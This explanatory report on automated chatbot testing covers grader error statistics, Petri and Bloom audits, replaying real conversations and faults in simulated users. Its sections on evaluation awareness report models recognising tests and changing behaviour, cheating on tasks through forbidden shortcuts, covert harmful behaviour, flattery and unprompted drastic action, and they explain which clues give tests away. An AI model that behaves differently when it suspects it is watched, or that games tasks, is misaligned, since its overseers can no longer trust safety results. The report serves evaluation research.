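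Counting the grader's errors explains why the correlation is so low. Those errors are missed failures plus false alarms, while the target's failures are the missed ones plus the caught ones. If the grader agrees with people no more often than the target passes, it makes at least as many errors as the target has failures. Missed failures count equally in both totals, so there must be at least as many false alarms as caught failures. At most half of the grader's flags are then correct, so its verdict leaves much uncertainty about whether the target failed.

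A grader can save less labour than the limit allows. In the rare-failure example, the target passes 99% of conversations and the grader agrees with people about 95% of the time, so the conditions hold. But ρ² is 0.13, so the grader makes 500 human labels at most as informative as about 575. A useless grader that passed everything would agree with people 99% of the time, so a high agreement rate is a poor measure of how much labour a grader saves.

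Dorner and colleagues present the limit mainly as a problem for testing new models that are better than the grader. Rare failures create the same problem even with a very capable grader. If a product fails 1% of the time, the limit applies unless the grader agrees with people on more than 99% of conversations.

In experiments on multiple-choice questions and pairs of chatbot answers, the factor rarely exceeded two, and did so mainly when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Those models are now old, but the theorem holds for any model that meets its conditions.

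The twofold limit doesn't apply when the grader makes fewer errors than the target has failures, as can happen when judging a reply is much easier than writing one. A grader with a fifth as many errors could in principle make each human label worth up to ten. In the example where the target failed about 30% of the time, the grader disagreed with people 7% of the time, so a factor of 2.6 was possible.

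The limit also holds only if people label a simple random sample. In the rare-failure example, a tester could instead label about 200 flagged conversations and 300 cleared ones, then weight the results by the size of each group. In theory, these 500 labels would give as precise an estimate as about 1,800 random ones, but the 300 cleared conversations would usually contain no failures, so an ordinary margin of error would be misleading. Pinterest similarly samples risky posts more often and corrects for this with weights.

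The older correction needs an even more accurate grader before it saves any human labels. A formula derived by Lee and colleagues implies that a grader equally accurate on good and bad conversations has to be right at least 85% of the time when half the conversations fail, and about 99% of the time when 1% fail. Below that accuracy, the human labels alone would give a more precise estimate of the failure rate. In a test on pairs of chatbot answers, none of seven graders was accurate enough.

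### How graders compare with people on conversations

On some questions, machine graders agree with experts about as well as the experts agree with one another. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports a study in which three clinicians rated the chatbot's safety in 90 simulated conversations. Agreement between the clinicians and four machine graders, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.76 to 0.81. Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77, according to *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes the test.

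Such comparisons can make the machine look better than it is. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), a study of spoken dialogue, Claude Opus 5 matched the majority verdict of five experts 89.3% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 77% to 88% of the time. But a majority makes fewer random mistakes than one person, so it is easier to agree with. Suppose each expert is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their mistakes are independent. Two experts would then agree 82% of the time, and a machine with the same accuracy would match the majority 89.3% of the time. The result therefore suggests that Claude Opus 5 grades about as well as one expert.

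Accuracy also depends on what the grader has to judge. In *ToolTurns* (2026), which tests agents that use tools during a conversation, agreement with people was 0.68 on whether the agent had completed the task but only 0.53 on the quality of the dialogue. Singh and colleagues found much larger gaps in 122 conversations about telephone and internet problems. People and two OpenAI models gave similar scores for efficiency, but people's scores for how safely the assistant handled irreversible actions were four to six times as high as the models'. The models' scores for user experience were about twice as high as people's, so no single adjustment could correct both errors.

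Human ratings can also help build a better grader. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used fewer than 100 ratings to choose and weight a set of automatic measures. This raised the rank correlation with human ratings of the helpfulness of chatbot replies from 0.26 to 0.32 for one model, but only from 0.33 to 0.34 for another. Testers who do this need new human ratings to measure the grader's errors, because it will probably seem more accurate than it is on the ratings used to build it.

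### People disagree too

Defenders of machine grading reply that human verdicts are also unreliable. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.41 between two people rating the same mental-health exchange, and 0.49 between a person and the machine. The two assistants in the Princeton audit also agreed only moderately. But the machine in the mental-health audit almost perfectly separated conversations chosen to be clearly high-risk from those chosen to be clearly low-risk, so borderline cases seem to cause most of the difficulty.

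This is a good reason not to treat one person's verdict as the truth, but it doesn't show that the machine is right. The corrections above treat human labels as correct, so any mistakes people make carry over into the corrected failure rate. If people wrongly failed 1% of good conversations, a true failure rate of 1% would come out as about 2%, even after a perfect correction for the machine's errors.

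People also tend to miss what they rarely see. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied this effect with people labelling medical images. They recommend giving labellers feedback on known cases, among which positives are more common than in the real work. For chatbot testing, this could mean mixing known failures into the transcripts that people read. The risk of misses is probably greatest among the cleared conversations, which contain only about one failure in a thousand in the rare-failure example.

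A second reader and a senior colleague who settles disputes will help when disagreement comes from carelessness. But two clinicians may read the same reply carefully and still disagree about whether the chatbot should have urged the user to call a crisis line. A majority vote would hide that disagreement, and a grader trained to match the vote would apply one side's view to every conversation. The tester should either have the clinicians agree on a written rule first or report the failure rate under each view.

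## Does the chatbot notice that a machine is testing it?

A chatbot shows test recognition, which researchers usually call evaluation awareness, when it notices that it is being tested. If this changes its behavior, even a perfect grader's verdict on the test conversation can be misleading about how the chatbot behaves in ordinary use. "Noticing" here refers to what the chatbot writes and what researchers can read from its internal signals, and doesn't imply consciousness.

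The usual worry is that recognition makes a product look safer than it is. Suppose a chatbot recognises a share *s* of test conversations, and fails in a fraction *f*₁ of those and *f*₀ of the rest. Then

measured failure rate = *s* × *f*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *f*₀

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives harmful advice in 10% of the conversations it takes to be real and 2% of those it takes to be tests, and that it recognises 60% of the tests. The measured rate would be 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%, while real users, whom it hardly ever mistakes for testers, would get harmful advice almost 10% of the time. Discarding the conversations in which the chatbot voiced suspicion isn't a reliable fix, because the scenarios most likely to elicit harmful advice may also be the most suspicious, and the remaining ones would then be too mild.

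Whether a chatbot notices that it is being tested matters less when noticing wouldn't help it perform better. For example, a bank's chatbot that has last year's fee in its instructions will quote the wrong fee whether or not it suspects a test.

### What gives a machine-written test away

A test might check whether a bank's chatbot would move money without proper authority. The simulated customer writes in tidy paragraphs that she is a widow, volunteers her late husband's account number and password, and mentions that nobody at the bank reads these chats. When the chatbot looks up the account, the testing software invents a balance, and it invents a different one when the chatbot looks again. Every detail of the customer's story leads to the transfer. A real customer would probably have left out half of it and brought up something unrelated, such as the branch's opening hours.

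Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes between clues that testers can avoid and clues inherent in what is being tested. Testers can mostly avoid implausible users, inconsistent tool results and obviously planted temptations. But a test of whether a chatbot would misuse its authority has to give it some authority, so testers can't remove that clue.

A scenario that leads too directly to a temptation can distort results even if the model never suspects a test. In earlier experiments by Anthropic, models playing office assistants found evidence of wrongdoing by their employer. Some tried to report it even when the "wrongdoing" was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following a familiar plot more than consistently trying to prevent harm.

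### Considering it, saying it and acting on it

A model may suspect that it is being tested, say so, or act differently because of it, and each needs its own measurement. Stated suspicion is the easiest to measure, because many models write out their reasoning before they answer and a grader can search that text for it. This measure gives only a lower bound on recognition, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

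In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in real use with the same model in traditional tests. They searched its written reasoning for statements that it suspected an alignment test, which checks whether a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. They also gave each finished conversation to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether the conversation was real or a test.

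| | Classified as a test when asked | Suspicion stated in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100.00% | 1.20% |

A fresh copy of GPT-5.2 could identify practically every test when asked, but the model under test rarely mentioned the possibility during the tests for cheating. The true rate of recognition could lie anywhere between the two columns, because the fresh copy had the whole conversation and a question that raised the idea, while the model under test had neither. Much of what revealed the tests was simple formatting, such as exam-style questions.

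Newer models very often consider that they might be being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Singapore lab Neo Research found the same pattern in several Chinese models. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on the lab's measure.

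Anthropic has also looked in Mythos 5.2's internal signals for recognition that it was being tested. An investigating program examined the signals from each automated audit, and a grader scored them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the signals linked recognition to a particular choice the model made. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The figures come from the system card, the company's report on its tests of a new model. cheema objects that the card contains little about whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a reader who knows only the 43% figure can't tell whether to adjust the safety results up or down.

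To measure how test recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to change whether the model believes it is being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers removed test recognition and fell when they added it. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of runs, but reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

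*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Adding a description of what the test measured raised its success rate substantially if the description was correct and lowered it substantially if the description was wrong.

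The two results are compatible, because peralice's added line revealed both that the test was a benchmark and what it measured. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would follow in real use. Testers therefore can't assume that a model will always look better when it recognizes a test. They also need to know what purpose the model infers for the test. The evidence so far comes mostly from agents carrying out tasks rather than chatbots answering customers.

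### Petri and its realism filter

Anthropic released Petri, a free program for automated audits, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short description of what to investigate, such as whether a model encourages a user's delusions. A language model called the auditor then plans the test, writes hidden instructions for the model being tested, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. The auditor can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. A grader then scores each transcript on qualities such as deception and flattery, and people read the most worrying ones.

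The first published results covered 14 models and 111 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly ahead of GPT-5, but Anthropic conceded that Sonnet 4.5's habit of speculating that it was being tested complicated the comparison. The lead was so small that the order could have changed if recognising the tests had even a modest effect on the model's behaviour.

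Petri 2.0, from January 2026, includes two changes meant to make the audits more convincing. A realism filter, itself a language model, checks everything the auditor is about to send and returns it for rewriting if it seems implausible. Anthropic also revised the scenarios by hand. It added concrete names, places and background so that the auditor had less to invent, removed statements that nobody was watching, and moved temptations later in the conversation, where they were less conspicuous.

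Anthropic tested the changes on ten target models, with two models as auditors and three as graders. On Claude models, the median drop in stated suspicion was 21.7% with the revised scenarios alone, 37.2% with the filter alone and 47.3% with both. If the two changes worked independently, we would expect a combined drop of about 51%, so they seem to remove mostly different clues. These drops are relative, so a model that had voiced suspicion in 30% of audits would still do so in about 16%.

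Anthropic expected unstated recognition (when a model notices the test but doesn't say so) to fall too, but had no firm evidence of how much. Removing the clues that models comment on can leave others in place. The rate of misaligned behaviour stayed about the same for most models, which suggests either that recognition had little effect on those scores or that a lot of unstated recognition remained.

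As a side effect of the changes, several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. When Anthropic read the transcripts, it found that some had missed the temptation among the mundane details. A tester who looked only at the scores might mistake this for restraint. To avoid this, the grader can record separately whether the target came across the temptation, and the tester can leave out the conversations where it didn't.

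Meridian Labs now develops Petri with AISI. Its *Inspect Petri* comes with more than 170 scenarios and 38 scoring dimensions, one of which is whether the chatbot recognizes that it is being tested. The realism filter is off by default.

### Paying for more realistic audits

Critique refinement repeatedly revises messages to make them more realistic, whereas a filter only rejects those that fall below some standard. A group that included researchers at AISI and Anthropic presented the method in September 2026. The auditor drafts a message or tool result, the target model itself criticises the draft's realism, and the auditor writes a new version. The target then picks the more realistic of the two. In the most expensive set-up, four of these drafting processes ran in parallel for two rounds each, and the winning drafts were compared in a knockout tournament.

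The researchers first checked their grader by having people mark transcripts for signs that the chatbot recognized the test, then comparing these marks with the scores of several models. They changed the grader to score one quality at a time and averaged the scores of the two models that agreed best with the human marks, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5. This makes the scores for stated suspicion more trustworthy, but human readers, like the models, can't see recognition that the chatbot doesn't state.

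For a second measure, the target saw an audit beside a real conversation and was asked which was real. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the audit half the time. Critique refinement roughly tripled how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 chose the audit, and halved stated suspicion. However, the rate stayed below 50%, so it must have started below about 17%. Each further gain also costs more than the last, because the rate rises only steadily while spending on computing multiplies. The target was both critic and judge, which could make the method look better than it is, although early experiments with other judges also showed improvements.

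More realistic audits found slightly more worrying behaviour in the two Claude models and slightly less in GPT-5.5. When the researchers used a similar amount of computation for longer audits with eight or nine branches, the worst branch showed more worrying behaviour than critique refinement had found. Some of that difference comes from picking the worst of several tries. Still, testers looking for faults in current models should probably use their computation for more attempts first, and for realism when a clean result has to be believable.

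The group also placed targets inside real coding programs, using those programs' own hidden instructions and tools. This made audits more convincing, especially when combined with critique refinement, but on its own it hardly changed how often targets said they suspected a test.

### Replaying real conversations

Testers can avoid most of the clues by starting from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. They cut each one off after a user's message, had a model write the next reply, and graded that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of its replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

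Replaying also estimates how common a fault will be, because the situations occur about as often as in real use. Where the rate of a fault changed by at least half between models, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. Replay's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, because many rates had barely changed. The worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, when the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live product.

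Tools are harder to replay, because a new model may look up something that the old one didn't. In coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the missing tool results. A judge shown a real and a simulated ending mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of earlier tool results and read-only versions of live services. A bank could do something similar, but only by giving the test access to a lot of confidential data.

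Privacy also limits which conversations are available. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and they excluded temporary chats and business accounts. People who discuss a bereavement or an illness may be more likely to choose a temporary chat, so the replayed set could contain too few of the conversations where a bad answer does the most harm.

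Outsiders usually have no such records. The best public substitute that Williams and colleagues tried was WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who agreed to have their chats published in return for free access to ChatGPT. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time. OpenAI points out that people who volunteer their chats may avoid sensitive subjects, and that habits have changed since the chats were collected.

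Like any representative sample, an archive of real conversations can miss rare faults. Replaying also stops after one reply, so it doesn't show how a real user would have reacted to that reply. A bank launching its first chatbot has nothing to replay, and a new feature will bring requests that no archive contains. Testers could change a few details in the most similar real conversation, which would keep most of the customer's wording. But if a language model makes the changes, it may put back the clues that replaying was meant to avoid.

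## How can the automated tester itself be tested?

If ten thousand test conversations turn up no failures, either the chatbot is good or the tester can't detect failures. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, ran hundreds of automated audits with Petri. In one run, the auditor model wrote its commands as plain text, so the software didn't carry them out and no audit took place. The graders gave the result the lowest possible score, the same score a perfectly behaved target would get.

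The more likely an automated tester is to catch a fault, the more a clean result lowers the probability that the chatbot has it. If the probability of a certain fault is 50% before the test, and the tester would catch that fault 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability to 9%. If the tester would catch it only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to 47%.

To catch a fault, a tester needs a scenario that triggers it, a simulated user that follows the scenario, a connection that delivers the chatbot's real replies, and a grader that flags the faulty reply. If these four parts work independently and succeed 80%, 80%, 95% and 90% of the time, the tester catches the fault only 55% of the time. Developers can measure this overall rate by planting faults in the chatbot and seeing how often the tester catches them. For example, a bank could load last year's fees into a copy of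 its chatbot. If the tester misses them, the bank has to check each part separately to find out why.

### Planted behaviours in Bloom

In December 2025 Anthropic released Bloom, a free program that measures how often a model shows a particular behaviour. Petri looks broadly for anything worrying, whereas Bloom starts from a description of one behaviour, such as flattery. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

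1. Understanding: a model reads the description and any example conversations, and works out what to look for.
2. Ideation: a model writes scenarios meant to bring out the behaviour, each with a situation, a user and instructions for the target.
3. Rollout: a model plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target uses.
4. Judgment: a grader scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and another model summarises the whole set.

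The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

Nobody knows how often a given model flatters people, so Gupta and colleagues had no true rates to compare with Bloom's. Instead, they used hidden instructions to give Claude models ten quirks, such as defending the dignity of inanimate objects or growing more cheerful as a conversation goes on. They ran 50 conversations with each quirky model and 50 with the same model without the instructions, and repeated this three times. The models that played the user and graded the conversations could not see the instructions.

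Bloom clearly separated the quirky model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten quirks. For example, according to Anthropic, the share of conversations in which the model defended objects rose from nearly zero to about 70%. The exception was self-promotion, where one set-up gave about 65% for the ordinary model and 57% for the quirky one. The scores alone could not rule out that the grader was over-reporting self-promotion, so the researchers' reading of the transcripts was needed to show that the ordinary model did promote itself about as often as the quirky one and there was no difference to detect.

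This test was easy in one respect, because the researchers used the same description of each behaviour to create the quirk and to tell Bloom what to look for. The result therefore shows that Bloom can detect a fault somebody has already described, but not that it would detect an unexpected one. The quirks were also fairly common, appearing in at least about 12% of the quirky models' conversations. A rare behaviour would often not appear at all in a set of 50 conversations.

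### The same target with a different tester

Gupta and colleagues also had four models play the user in fixed sets of scenarios for three of the quirks, keeping the target and the grader the same. When GPT-5 played the user, the increasingly cheerful model scored only about one point above the ordinary one, compared with about six points when the other models did. A researcher who had tried only GPT-5 might have concluded that the model barely had the quirk.

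Slater and colleagues found even larger differences when they tested coding agents. They scored Grok 4.5 from 1 to 10 for cheating on impossible programming tasks, with 20 audits in each set-up. The average score was 1.7 when GPT-5.6 Sol ran the audits and 4.8 when Grok 4.5 ran them. Giving the Grok auditor real software for inspiration lowered the score to 1.3. Giving it records of Grok's behaviour on a related test and a summary of that test raised it to 9.1. The summary alone produced most of the increase, and the effect of the records disappeared when the researchers described cheating in different terms. They recommend trying several auditor models before the main study. This seems a minimum precaution, since any one of these set-ups would have looked reasonable on its own.

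The choice of model to write the scenarios also affects what gets tested. Gupta and colleagues asked several models for 100 questions that would test a chatbot for political bias, then had another model classify them. GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral questions. Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model, while Kimi K2 wrote significantly more with a conservative slant. A chatbot that gives slanted answers only to slanted questions would probably look balanced if GPT-5 had written the test. Changing the model doesn't solve every coverage problem, however, because none of them wrote many questions about culture, one of the three types in the classification.

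Bloom's first version had a diversity setting that determined how many scenarios were new. At 0.2, a set of 50 consisted of ten base scenarios and four altered copies of each. If the results within each group of five had a correlation of 0.5, the 50 conversations would be equivalent to only about 17 independent tests, by the formula given earlier. Bloom's own ratings of variety closely followed the setting, so they at least distinguished varied sets from repetitive ones.

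Meridian Labs' *Behaviors*, part of the guide to the current version, has users choose the number of scenarios and the number of variations separately. Five scenarios with two variations each give 15 tests, counting the originals. A variation makes one small change, such as a different name for the user, or adds emotional pressure. Choosing the two numbers separately makes it harder to mistake 15 tests for 15 different situations.

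Altered copies and repeats can still show how stable a result is. When Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times, scores hardly varied for scenarios with very high or low averages but varied a lot for those in the middle. Testers with a limited budget should therefore mainly repeat scenarios whose first results are borderline.

To check the grader, the researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the transcripts in the same order. The correlation was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers had refined the grading instructions using the Claude models' mistakes, which probably helped those models.

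With only 40 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the best grader runs from roughly 0.7 to 0.93. The transcripts covered 12 behaviours, and about three transcripts each is too few to show much about how well the grader judges any one behaviour. The researchers also chose transcripts from across the whole range of scores, whereas in an ordinary test most conversations are fine. A grader that easily separates terrible replies from good ones may do much worse at ranking replies that are nearly all acceptable.

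Graders also differed in how consistently they scored the same transcript. Over five attempts, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied considerably.

### Ten faults planted in simulated users

In their comparison of six simulators using 351 real sessions, Zhou and colleagues also planted faults in the simulated user to test whether the measures researchers use to judge simulators would detect those faults.

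For each real session, a model wrote a profile of the person's goal, requirements and style, and a simulated user with that profile replayed the session with an agent. The researchers then replayed it with one thing deliberately wrong. The opening message, the files and the type of agent were the same in both replays, although the conversations could develop differently from there. For each measure, they calculated

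average drop = (1/*n*) × Σ (score of normal replay − score of faulty replay)

over *n* pairs, and counted the fault as caught if the 95% confidence interval for the drop lay entirely above zero. They also compared the average scores of whole groups of sessions. A set of measures got credit for a fault if any one of its measures caught it.

The table lists the ten faults and shows which ones were caught by three earlier sets of measures. The last column is from a separate test in which two people tried to pick the faulty replay from each pair. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

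| What the faulty simulated user does | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours one agent | No | No | No | 53% |
| Stays dissatisfied whatever the agent does | Yes | Yes | Yes | 51% |
| Approves broken work | Yes | No | No | 66% |
| Stops too early | No | No | Yes | 51% |
| States every requirement at the start | Yes | Yes | Yes | 50% |
| Pursues a different goal | No | Yes | No | 57% |
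| Forgets its requirements | No | No | Yes | 53% |
| Writes in the wrong style | Yes | No | Yes | 57% |
| Helps the agent fix its mistakes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 51% |
| Switches language | Yes | Yes | No | 68% |

No set caught more than six faults. A fourth set, based on the 100-point similarity score from the τ-bench study led by Xuhui Zhou, caught none. Some measures gave the faulty group the higher score. When simulated users approved broken work, VISTA's best measure did this about 99% of the time, perhaps because a user who never objects has fewer chances to contradict its profile.

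Between them, the three sets in the table caught every fault except favouritism, although SWE-Together only barely caught the forgotten requirements. Someone choosing a simulator could therefore test the candidates fairly well by combining existing measures and adding one for favouritism.

Zhou and colleagues instead built a new set of measures with three levels. The first compares how simulated users rank several agents with a reference ranking, using each user's reactions:

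satisfaction = acceptances + decisions to stop − corrections − rejections

Dividing this total by the number of reactions keeps longer conversations from automatically counting for more. The next level compares simulated and real users as groups, including how often they report errors and how much of the information they provide. The last level checks whether each simulated user keeps the goal, requirements and manner of the person it represents.

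The new measures caught all ten faults, but the researchers had chosen the faults themselves and designed the measures to fill the gaps they had found. Even if the ten had been a random sample, catching all of them would show with 95% confidence only that the measures catch more than about 74% of possible faults. The rule for counting a catch was also lenient, because a flag from any one measure was enough. If ten independent measures each had a 2.5% chance of flagging a harmless change, at least one would flag it 22% of the time.

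The new measures were also poor at detecting simulated users that stopped too early. This fault made the users look more realistic as a group, because they normally talked for longer than real people and stopping early brought their conversations closer to the real length. The checks on individual conversations barely caught it, and the other measures missed it.

Detecting a fault from averages across many conversations is also much easier than identifying the faulty conversations. Zhou and colleagues pooled five of the faults and set a pass mark that let through 5% of the faulty replays. At that mark, their best measure for individual conversations kept only 10% of the normal ones, so a tester who used it to filter a set of test conversations would discard nearly all of them.

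None of the six simulators led on all three levels. SimulatorArena's was best at ranking agents, with 57 points out of 100. A simulator the researchers built on Claude Sonnet 5 was best at matching real users as a group, with 87, and another they built on GPT-5.6 Terra was best at representing individuals, with 84. Those two scored only 47 and 42 for ranking agents.

Simulated users also had these problems when no fault had been planted. In one session, a person had asked for a YouTube channel with a logo and a banner. One agent delivered the image files, while another delivered only text to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

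### A check for each part

A tester can measure each part separately. The amounts of reading below are rules of thumb for a test of 10,000 conversations. No study has established the right amounts, so these are based on the precision that samples of this size give.

| Part | Measure | Human reading |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Share that are invalid, and number of distinct situations | 100 scenarios |
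| Simulated user | Share of conversations in which it keeps to all its instructions | 100 conversations, each beside the user's instructions |
| Connection | Share of conversations that reach the right version and contain complete replies | About 20 raw logs, plus an example of every error |
| Grader | Share of failures missed, and share of good conversations wrongly flagged | Several hundred conversations, including many that passed |

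The same 100 conversations can count towards the grader's sample, provided the readers answer both sets of questions.

### Scenarios

A scenario is valid if a real user could be in that situation and the product could respond correctly. The scenario in which a driver had to reach Lübeck by seven without using a motorway might fail the second condition. If people read 100 randomly chosen scenarios and find none invalid, the true share of invalid scenarios is probably below 3%. If they find five, it could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

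Scenarios built from real conversations need this check too. In one session that Zhou and colleagues used, the agent had suggested two speech models, but the profile listed them as the *user's* requirements. A new agent that sensibly chose other models could have appeared to ignore an instruction.

Machine graders can help remove the worst scenarios. The grader in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* scores how realistic each scenario is and whether the target seems to recognise the test. Its scores are less useful for comparing similar scenarios. Three graders in the study by Slater and colleagues hardly agreed on realism, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15 or less, where 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers attribute this to nearly all the scores lying in a narrow range. Human reading is also still necessary with a realism filter like Petri's.

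To check variety, the readers can sort the same 100 scenarios by situation and compare the result with a list of what customers ask about. Mode collapse will show up as a few crowded groups, and gaps, such as the missing questions about culture, as empty ones. Planting a fault in the chatbot can help check whether the tester reaches rare situations, without much reading. For example, a bank could make a copy of its chatbot that quotes the wrong fee only when a customer mentions a bereavement. If 10,000 conversations never trigger the fault, no scenario reached that situation.

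### The simulated user

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) turns each simulated customer's instructions into a list of rules, such as waiting for the agent to ask before giving information. Its main measure is the share of conversations in which the customer follows every rule. This is strict, because a customer that follows each of six rules 97% of the time, independently, follows all six only 83% of the time.

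The study tested seven simulators on 375 tasks, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on which simulator played the customer. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulated customer had broken a rule. The most expensive simulator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost about ten times as much per conversation as the open model Gemma-31B but followed all its rules less often (77.8% against 84.5%).

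The most common violation was giving information too soon. One customer opened with a name and phone number before the agent had asked for either. On average this lowered the agent's success rate by only four points, so the problem was hard to detect from the final score. But in successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call because the customer had already done part of its work. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) describes a similar problem in a test of whether agents keep up with changing requests. When the simulated user restated the complete final request near the end, the measured difficulty disappeared.

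Simulated users also drift away from their goals. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), a standard simulator failed 137 of 500 tasks. About half of the errors in those conversations were skipped steps, steps in the wrong order or giving up on the preferred option too early. *ARGUS* (2026) reports that many conversations passed even though the simulated user had broken its instructions or taken a forbidden shortcut, with false-pass rates from 20.6% to 64.7% depending on the simulator and the model behind it. A successful task is therefore not evidence that the simulated user behaved properly.

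Invented facts are easier to check when there is a record of what happened. In a telephone-support task, one simulated customer said it was turning off Airplane Mode but never did, and the phone's settings stayed the same. Jain and Sandhu compared the simulated customers' recorded actions with the required ones in 658 conversations and found an action missing in 54. In 23 of those, the machine grader had passed the customer on every rule. Software can make this comparison for every conversation at almost no cost.

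Several studies have people read a small sample of the simulated user's messages. *When Users Change Their Minds* reports that 96% of 100 messages were faithful to the instructions, and *AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports four wrong answers among 312. Both figures are for single messages, and a whole conversation is more likely to contain an error. If 4% of messages are wrong and the errors are independent, a conversation with ten user messages has a 34% chance of containing at least one. At *AppWorld-UL*'s error rate, the chance is 12%. Reading whole conversations and counting those with any error is a better check.

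The readers also need the simulated user's instructions beside the transcript. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people who compared two replays picked out the faulty one only 56% of the time. Many of these faults look natural unless the reader knows what the user was supposed to want. Jain and Sandhu's reading covered ten complete tasks and 50 further rules and verdicts. They concede that using a single reader is a limitation, but this small check led them to change their method twice.

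### The connection

Software can do most of this check. For every conversation, it should record the time, the version and settings it requested, any error message, and whether the last reply was complete. Jain and Sandhu found that their software had not passed on a setting, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the customer without extended reasoning. Labeling the result only "Sonnet 4.6" would have been misleading.

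The bank can also ask its chatbot a few questions that only the complete product can answer, such as one about a fee that appears in its hidden instructions but not in the model's training data. A wrong answer suggests the test has reached the model without those instructions. An outside tester has no access to the instructions and has to compare a sample of answers with the website by hand.

Cut-off replies are worth checking for automatically because people can overlook them. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, weakened an agent by limiting the length of its replies or the number of steps it could take. One conversation that broke off in the middle of the task, and so failed it, received the highest human rating of any weakened version, 4.6 out of 7. Recording whether each conversation had finished would have caught this failure at no extra cost. But only 3.5% of 1,485 failures by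 ordinary agents were of this kind, so finishing a conversation is not evidence that the agent did well.

Testers should count conversations that did not run as missing, not as passes. Slater and colleagues had to leave out GPT-5.6's audits of harmful requests because a safety filter had blocked many of the model's messages. Results tend to be missing where failures are most likely. Suppose 100 scenarios concern self-harm, the model playing the user refuses 80 of them, and the chatbot fails five of the remaining 20. Counting the refusals as passes gives a failure rate of 5%, but the rate among conversations that took place is 25%.

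### The grader

The main measures of an automated grader are the two error rates needed to correct for its mistakes. Correlation with human scores can't replace them, because a grader that is too lenient may still rank every conversation correctly.

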